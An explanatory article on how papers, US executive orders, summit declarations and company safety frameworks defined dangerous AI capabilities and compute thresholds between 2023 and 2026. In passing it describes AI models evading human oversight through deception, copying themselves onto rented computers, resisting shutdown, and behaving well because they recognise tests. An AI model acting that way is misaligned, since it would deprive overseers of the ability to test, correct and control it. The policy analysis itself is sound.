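# How policy documents define dangerous AI capabilities

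## What a dangerous capability is and how documents define one

A dangerous capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that could cause or enable severe harm if someone misuses the model or if people lose control of it. The usual example is helping a novice make a biological weapon, and another is breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Between 2023 and 2026, governments and AI companies wrote the idea into executive orders, laws, summit declarations and company policies. They needed a rule about which abilities count so that they could oversee a few models more closely without putting the same burden on the rest.

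The models at issue are general-purpose, meaning the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. Those at or near the highest level of ability of their time are called frontier models. Because that level keeps rising, definitions of the frontier tend to be relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its scores across a wide range of standard tests are at most a year behind the best available. Frontier models and dangerous models are overlapping but different categories. A model can stop being frontier without losing any ability, and the same paper warns that some systems may be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores.

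### Capability, risk and harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped produce, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. Its glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Harm is what happens to people, such as death, injury, lost money or services that stop.

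The ability to find flaws in software is an example of a capability. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that frontier AI agents can now find previously unknown flaws on their own. As early as spring 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had used leading models to find 15 "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. This ability has not harmed anyone so far, and if the maker runs the search first, the maker can repair the flaws.

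The risk depends on who else runs the search and against whom. Meserole pointed to small, poorly funded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers used to consider them not worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. The chance of an attack on a small town's water plant can therefore rise even if nothing at the plant changes. It can fall again once the operator fixes its software, even if the model remains just as capable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that whether a new capability shifts the balance between attackers and defenders depends on real-world barriers as well as technical potential. The harm itself comes later, when the pumps stop or the water makes people ill.

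The way a developer releases a model changes the risk without changing the model's capabilities. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse customers, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run the model, and the company cannot recall the copies.

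### The two papers of 2023

The term came into AI policy through two papers that appeared in May and July 2023. Seven people were authors of both.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how a developer could find out in time that a model could do extreme harm. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. Its examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and political disruption on the order of a war between states. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. Five are useful for attacking or influencing people: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and weapons acquisition. Two more are long-horizon planning and the ability to build further AI systems. The last two would help a model escape human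 oversight: situational awareness, which includes telling a test from real use, and self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of its environment, earns money and rents computers to run on.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Tests for dangerous capabilities address the first, and "alignment evaluations" address the second, for example by checking whether a model resists shutdown. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Because of that assumption, a model's good behavior in ordinary use doesn't count in its favor until the developer argues that it can release the model safely.

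Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that testing can miss a lot. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance. A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 2023 this was mostly a concern about future systems, but by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models were distinguishing tests from real deployment more often. For both reasons, failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one.

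The July paper turned the idea into a proposal for regulation. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They gave four examples:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading persuasive, individually tailored disinformation with little instruction from a user;
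- offensive cyber abilities that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception.

They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they wanted would have to begin before anyone knew a model's capabilities. They left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. One such system, a drug-discovery tool that researchers had set to look for poisons, generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including some known chemical weapons.

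Anderljung and colleagues conceded that they could not say where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" lay and that their wording was too imprecise for a law. An appendix considered alternatives. An expert regulator could keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities, but the list might grow until it overburdened developers. A legislature could limit that growth by prescribing factors to weigh, such as the probability and scale of the harm, but those estimates would be difficult and contentious. Both options had a timing problem, because a developer needs to know before training whether a rule will apply, and a model's capabilities can be observed only afterwards. The simplest way to avoid this problem was to base the rule on the amount of computation used in training.

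### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations on decimal numbers. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a training run is its training compute. The figure Anderljung and colleagues suggested was 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would need about 116 days.

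A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while the laws of California and New York set theirs at 10^26. By June 2025, at least 30 models had crossed the lower threshold, but only a handful had crossed the higher one.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which extra safeguards or oversight apply. The developer tests the trained model and compares the result with that level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The Forum is a non-profit supported by member companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

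Neither kind of threshold measures risk itself, though thresholds in other industries do. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). AI lacks aviation's long record of failures, and estimates of its risks are still highly unreliable. The paper therefore recommends using compute, a very imperfect proxy for danger, as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Companies would then decide how much risk they would accept, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. How well compute works even as a first filter is disputed.

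### "Critical", "large-scale" and "national-security-relevant"

Drafters rarely write "dangerous" on its own. They reach for a qualifier, and the common ones have several meanings each.

"Critical" has at least four meanings in these documents. The first is a tier of ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its Critical tier, which covers capabilities that bring "a qualitatively new threat vector". The second is a size of harm. US state legislators have used "critical harm" for events above a set number of casualties or dollars. The third is a type of infrastructure, meaning facilities of major importance to society in fields such as energy, food or transport. The fourth appears in state law, where a "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report. A case can be critical in one sense but not in others. If an intruder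 shuts down a water plant for an afternoon, the attack has hit critical infrastructure, but the harm may fall far short of critical harm, and the model that helped may sit below its developer's Critical tier.

"Large-scale" can describe the casualties and damage a model might cause or the amount of compute used to train it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* uses the first sense when it refers to "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm to society. There is no standard threshold for such harm. The UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage, while the May 2023 paper on extreme risks set its threshold at tens of thousands of deaths. Small training runs can also produce dangerous models, as the drug-discovery tool with its 40,000 poisons shows, so confusing the two senses can mislead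 readers about which models are dangerous.

"National-security-relevant" is the loosest of these terms. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which scores American policy texts, describes the field as protection from adversaries who use AI for espionage, cyberwarfare, disinformation and military advantage. Weapons of mass destruction also belong in this field. Gupta and Reddie (2026) object in *The LLM Mirage* that US policy has no settled definition of "AI weaponization", so officials can easily renegotiate thresholds when domestic priorities change. They would define the term by intent and capability, with reference to effects and the international law of war. Their objection has force because military advantage, unlike an epidemic, is relative, so a government may want a capability for its own forces and still call it a threat when a rival has it.

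AI developers set thresholds, and the safeguards tied to them, in documents called safety frameworks. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks address "large-scale risks to public safety and national security". It narrows this to risks that go beyond what existing tools already make possible, could be severe and widespread, have a credible path to extreme harm, and could happen suddenly or be irreversible.

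### The seven parts of a complete definition

A definition must specify seven things before anyone can apply it to an actual model. The right-hand column gives an example of each, taken from an invented rule about software flaws.

| Part | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | In which field does the danger lie? | Cyberattack |
| Level of ability | How good must the model be? | Finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help |
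| Whose ability it raises | Who can now do what they could not do before? | Criminals with ordinary programming skills |
| Baseline | Compared with what? | The same people with a search engine and existing hacking tools |
| Size of harm | How bad could the result be? | 100,000 people without water or power for a week |
| Who decides | Who judges that a model has crossed the line? | A government testing center |
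| What follows | What must happen then? | No release until the developer adds safeguards |

The list of domains has narrowed since 2023. Both early papers included persuasion or disinformation. By June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum saw consensus emerging on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats, and AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions or speed up AI research.

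A definition should consider the level of ability together with the person whose ability rises. A model might help an amateur make a known chemical weapon without being able to help an expert design a new pathogen, or the reverse. For loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system, the ability that matters is the model's own.

Definitions are most often vague about the baseline, which is what the model is compared against. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with not having it. An uplift study measures this by comparing how people perform on a task with the model and without it, for instance with only ordinary internet access. Marginal risk is a related idea applied to society as a whole, and means the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and public information already allow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk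 Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. In 2025, Anthropic used a 2023 baseline in its initial assessments, while Microsoft used the tools available at the time, including models with published weights.

A moving baseline can miss a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. Suppose a rule covers any model that raises a novice's chance of success by more than five percentage points over what is already available. If six models in a row each add four points, none of them crosses the line, but together they raise the novice's chance by 24 points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids it, but holds a careful developer to a standard that its competitors may have dropped.

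Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much. In company frameworks, the developer both sets the threshold and judges whether its own model has reached it, though it has an obvious interest in the answer.

Documents usually attach an if-then rule to a capability level: if a model reaches the level, the developer must do something it did not have to do before. In the Frontier Model Forum's description, reaching the capability threshold triggers closer assessment and stronger safeguards. A second judgment then determines whether the model, with those safeguards in place, is fit for release or further training. The duty may be only to report to an agency. Shevlane and colleagues wanted sufficiently worrying test results to delay a planned training run or pause one already under way.

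## Executive Order 14110 and dual-use foundation models

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating frontier models. The order covered much of federal AI policy, from hiring to privacy. Its rules on dangerous capabilities applied to models it called dual-use foundation models. The definition of these models gives three examples of danger, which match three of the four that Anderljung and colleagues had listed, and omits the fourth, disinformation.

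### The definition, clause by clause

Section 3(k) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) first describes the kind of model it covers. The model must be trained on broad data, which excludes a system trained only on chest X-rays. It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its training data, without labels added by people. It has at least "tens of billions of parameters", or weights, and works across a wide range of contexts.

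NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that AI researchers generally use the term "foundation model" without the order's size minimum, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. A model with eight billion parameters would fall outside the order's definition even if it matched a much larger one at designing toxins.

The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety. The order does not define "serious" by a number of deaths or dollars. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. This matters because fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that the original model seldom shows.

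The three examples follow the words "such as by", so they illustrate the test without exhausting it.

The most complete example covers "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. It specifies a field and a type of user, and "lowering" implies a comparison with how hard the task was before. A model that helps only trained virologists does not fit the example, though it could still meet the general test.

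The cyber example covers models that enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many kinds of targets. It doesn't specify a type of user or a baseline for comparing the model's help, so helping either a foreign intelligence service or a novice would count.

The last example is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The phrase can describe a model that hides its behavior from its developer or, read literally, a person who uses a model to hide from inspectors.

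The definition ends by saying that a model still counts if its developer provides it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting the unsafe capabilities. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents therefore remains a dual-use foundation model if it would otherwise be able to answer them. Refusals can fail, and someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing, so the rule makes sense for deciding which models the government should know about. It would make less sense as a test for release, because no safeguard could exempt a model.

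In interviews for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), many experts independently called existing definitions of dual-use capabilities too vague. The paper warned that this vagueness could lead companies afraid of liability to send the government too many reports, and lead others to stay silent for fear that a report would fall outside legal protections. It recommended specific thresholds for "serious risk" and a longer list of capabilities that would include persuasion, long-term planning and self-replication.

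### What companies had to report

The order avoided much of this difficulty by using compute to decide who had to report. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to do so, had to provide three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

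- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful or unexpected behavior, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication, and the use of software "to influence real or virtual events". The reporting duty therefore covered influence, although the definition no longer did.

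The Secretary was also to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that would bring a model or computing cluster under these duties. Until then, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both thresholds counted integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the duties by switching from one to the other.

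Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would reach the reporting threshold for general models, 10^26 operations, in about 11.6 days and the threshold for biological models, 10^23, in about 17 minutes. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical maximum, but the difference shows why the government could use cluster reports to anticipate a large general model but would find them of little use for a biological one.

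The thresholds and the definition did not cover the same models. The interim rule applied to "any model" above the thresholds, so a specialized protein model with one billion parameters could require a report without being a dual-use foundation model. But a model that met every clause of the definition would not require one if it was trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations.

A separate provision, based on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, directed Commerce to propose rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could assist in cyberattacks. Until Commerce settled on a better test, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the reportable size.

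### The 2024 Memorandum: from examples to tests

A year later, Biden assigned responsibility for the dangers to particular agencies. His National Security Memorandum of October 24, 2024, made the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the government's main contact for developers. It gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the memorandum's unclassified version in *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

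| Danger | Who was to test | Task and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | AI Safety Institute; National Security Agency (NSA) for classified tests | NSA to be able to measure, within 120 days, how far a misused model could speed up attacks |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Rapid testing ability sought within 120 days; initial evaluations completed within 180 |
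| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute; Energy and Homeland Security to help plan classified tests | Plan for classified tests within 210 days; pilot project within 270 |
| Malicious autonomous behavior | AI Safety Institute | Part of the voluntary tests before release |

These tasks changed the meaning of the examples. The order referred to models that lower the barrier for non-experts, but the Memorandum referred to models that can "accelerate development" of biological or chemical weapons, which includes helping experts. The Memorandum replaced evasion of human control with the ability to carry out malicious behavior autonomously. The institute was also to test whether a model could automate the development of other models with the same dangerous abilities.

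The Memorandum turned the order's phrase about easy modification into a testing method. The Department of Energy was to test models largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might improve their performance. It had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation after receiving a model at a suitable level of classification. Developers did not have to submit their models. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer, but the Memorandum provided no power to stop the model's release.

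### The diffusion rule and model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a stricter rule based on the same threshold. This export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models", according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. It treated the weights of these models much like advanced chips, requiring companies to have a license or an exemption to send them abroad. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had already published.

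Training compute was a practical threshold for export controls because exporters could find the figure in their own records, whereas a capability test would have required customs officials to resolve scientific disputes in fields such as virology. However, the license requirement covered harmless models above the threshold and missed dangerous ones below it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

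### What ended in 2025 and what survived

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duties lost their legal basis after less than 15 months. On January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American AI leadership. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 order published in the Federal Register, cites Executive Order 14179 as a foundation of his AI policy.

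After the order ended, the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to test models before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are voluntary, as the Memorandum's tests were, and cover the models' capabilities and their implications for national security.

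The order's compute figure also inspired state legislators, who wrote high training thresholds into their own bills. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026. That order defines the models it covers by cyber capability instead of compute.

### Marginal risk in NIST's guidance

The order's definition has no general baseline, but NIST's guidance supplies one. The latest version of that guidance, the second public draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), quotes the order's definition and came out days before Trump rescinded the order. The public comment period closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the draft as still under review after that date.

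The guidance is voluntary and covers deliberate misuse, not accidents. It applies to marginal risk, "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". A developer starts with a threat profile, which identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model helps with each task, and what the harm would be. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of that harm, taking into account the tools that attackers already have and the physical barriers that remain.

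The whole chain of steps matters in biology because a model that helps people plan a procedure may not help them complete it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

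To illustrate that result with invented numbers, suppose 10% of novices with only the internet can write a usable protocol, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 34%. Suppose also that 5% of people with a usable protocol can carry out the laboratory work, and that 10% of those can obtain what they need and release the result. For simplicity, assume the model changes neither figure.

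Without the model, a novice's chance of completing the whole chain is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 2,000. With it, the chance is about 1 in 580. The model adds 24 percentage points at the writing stage but only about 0.12 points overall. It also more than triples the overall chance, so a regulator expecting hundreds of attempts would have reason to worry. The order did not specify which of these figures "substantially lowering the barrier" refers to.

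If a later model raised the success rate in the laboratory from 5% to 15%, the overall chance would rise to about 1 in 190, even if the model wrote no better protocols. The marginal risk of the first model would fall to zero if a freely available model already gave novices the same help. The laboratory trial supports treating practical work as a barrier for the models it tested, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Its result was not statistically significant in 153 people, which does not rule out a modest effect.

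### Compute as a proxy for danger

Measuring marginal risk in this way takes experts months and sometimes requires a laboratory, while a developer can calculate training compute in an afternoon, before training begins. This is the main argument for compute thresholds. Another is that they exempt universities and small companies that cannot afford a training run large enough to cross them.

Compute is also related to ability. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, uses models' test scores to estimate their compute when developers have not disclosed it. When it tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a fairly close link for quantities that range over many powers of ten. But the scores come from general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are less closely linked to danger. NIST's guidance calls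 compute a useful heuristic in some cases, with "limited precision" and an uncertain relationship to misuse risk.

The relationship between compute and capability also changes as developers find more efficient ways to train. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If an ability required 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, three years of progress at the slow end of that range would reduce the requirement to about 4 × 10^24, below even the European Union's threshold of 10^25. At the fast end, it would be under 10^21, well within the reach of ordinary data centers.

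Developers can also improve a model's abilities after the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. It also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets comparable abilities with much less compute. The paper quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

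A model can improve without further training if it does more computation while answering, for example by reasoning at length or trying many solutions and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold regimes it examined accounts for this computation. Epoch AI does not apply its method to reasoning models because this extra computation may mean that their scores no longer track training compute.

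Compute thresholds can also miss specialized models. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, although a model trained on gene sequences may be more useful for creating a pathogen than any chatbot. The order sensibly set a lower threshold for biological models, but it covered only those trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a general model with a modest share of such data would fall under the higher threshold.

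Larger models are not always much more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Few models crossed the order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed none believed to exceed it. The first model known to do so, xAI's Grok-3, was released in February 2025, a month after the order was rescinded, though xAI would have had to report the training beforehand.

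Developers can easily measure the compute they use to train a model, but outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI's public list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Two of the 33 are above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. A comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on the chips the company probably had. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030.

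According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models therefore has to keep raising the threshold, but one who wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering it, because models need less compute each year to reach that ability. The order let the Secretary of Commerce update the figure, but no single figure can serve both purposes.

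Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that supports well-designed thresholds, another that would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and a third that would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. It suggests studying hybrids that depend on both compute and test results. The third position is the strongest for general models, and is close to the first filter that Koessler and colleagues recommended. It helps less with small biological models, because the regulator may never notice their developers.

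## The Bletchley and Seoul summit texts

Two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The order could bind only companies within reach of US law, while governments at Bletchley looked for wording they could share. In May 2024, a second summit, hosted by South Korea and the UK, added two more texts, one from companies and one from ministers. None of the three texts is legally binding.

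| | Bletchley Declaration | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 1–2, 2023 | May 21, 2024 | May 22, 2024 |
| Who agreed | 28 countries and the EU | 16 companies at first, later 20 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Dangers named | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | None beyond "severe risks" | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
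| Level fixed | None | Each company sets its own | None, but governments plan to propose some |
| What follows above the level | Nothing | No development or deployment unless safeguards reduce the risk enough | Nothing |

### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) places particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems that could cause harm. Those narrow systems could include the drug-discovery tool that generated 40,000 candidate poisons, a tool the US order's definition would not have covered.

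The Bletchley Declaration describes two ways in which frontier models could do great damage. People could misuse them on purpose, or people could lose control of models that don't do what their makers intended. The declaration expresses most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and it also mentions disinformation, which the definition in the US order had omitted.

The Bletchley Declaration describes the size of the harm only as "serious, even catastrophic". It gives no example of a dangerous task, no baseline and no level of ability, so an official could not use it to decide from test results whether a model was dangerous. This vagueness probably made it easier for countries as different as the United States and China to agree. Each country remained free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

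### How "intolerable risk" works

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At Seoul, companies promised to do so by the next summit, planned for France in February 2025. The first 16 companies to make this promise included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

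Their promises, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), form a procedure:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It explains how it chose them, gives examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close each model is to the line.
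3. It says which safeguards will keep the risk within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behavior or protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. It sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. If no safeguards can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The Seoul commitments contain no common measure of intolerable risk, so two companies can follow them and still treat the same model differently. Suppose one company decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. It estimates that its new model would add a 1 in 2,000 chance without safeguards. A filter that stops nine out of ten dangerous uses lowers this to 1 in 20,000, so the company may release the model. If outsiders later show that the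 filter stops only half of those uses, the chance is 1 in 4,000, and the company must add better safeguards or withdraw the model. A competitor with a limit of 1 in 1,000 could release the same model with no filter.

Companies can seldom estimate such probabilities, and a note to the commitments lets them define thresholds by capability instead. The procedure then fits less well, because safeguards can bring a risk back below a threshold but leave the model's capability unchanged. A company that uses capability thresholds also needs a standard for judging whether its safeguards are good enough, which the commitments do not provide. The US order needed no such standard because its definition ignored safeguards.

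The promise not to "develop" is the most demanding part of the text, because a dangerous model can do harm before release if it is stolen or escapes. But the duty to assess a model before and during training applies only "as appropriate", so a company that tests late may find that it has already built a model it promised not to build.

The companies would seek input on thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments, again "as appropriate". They could withhold details whose publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, though they should still share those details with trusted actors. They could also change their approach as the science developed if they explained the change publicly. The commitments cover only general-purpose models at the level of the most advanced, so they exclude the narrow systems that the governments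 had mentioned at Bletchley.

### What the ministers added

The companies had named no specific danger, but a day later the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) named two.

The first capability the Seoul ministers list is a model's potential to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. The US order's example was about non-experts, so a terrorist group with a trained chemist fits the Seoul wording better. A government's own weapons program fits neither description. The ministers left out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the US order had included, and they did not say how much assistance counts as meaningful or what it should be compared with.

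The second is the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy itself to other computers and adapt there without permission. Shevlane and colleagues had separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. The ministers counted either one, so a model able to copy itself raises concern even if it has never done so.

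The ministers did not name cyber operations or disinformation, although the Bletchley Declaration had listed cybersecurity first among its fields of special concern. *Computer Weekly* wrote in *AI Seoul Summit* that the statement "lacked specificity". This is fair for the thresholds but less so for the weapons clause, which has the most exact wording in any of the three texts.

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on the thresholds at which risks become severe. The ministers made a weaker promise than the companies, stating an "ambition" to develop proposals before the summit in France, whereas the companies had committed to publish. China took part in the Seoul talks but did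 not sign the ministers' statement.

### Who kept the promise

By February 2025, the number of companies behind the commitments had risen to 20, including the chipmaker Nvidia. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers at the Paris summit that month emphasized AI's benefits over its risks, which cast doubt on the future of the Seoul goals.

Many of the companies did publish frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025 it included frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve frameworks, still far fewer than the 20 signatories. It judged each one against 65 criteria, because the existence of a framework is little evidence of what the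 company has committed to do.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks and found that all of them adopted the central promise, setting conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient.

The Seoul text asks for an explanation of how thresholds were defined, but such explanations were harder to find. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reviewed several leading developers in November 2025, not all of them Seoul signatories. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not included how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind attributed its own to "ongoing analysis" without giving the details. A companion review, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), found no public safety framework for three of the companies. It also criticized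 Anthropic's policy for not specifying how the company would look for new kinds of risk before deployment, though it acknowledged that Anthropic's red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws could help.

The promise to publish is also the easiest to check. To tell whether a company has respected its own threshold, an outsider needs the test results, an account of the safeguards and some knowledge of the company's unreleased models, all of which the company controls.

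### Should governments set the thresholds?

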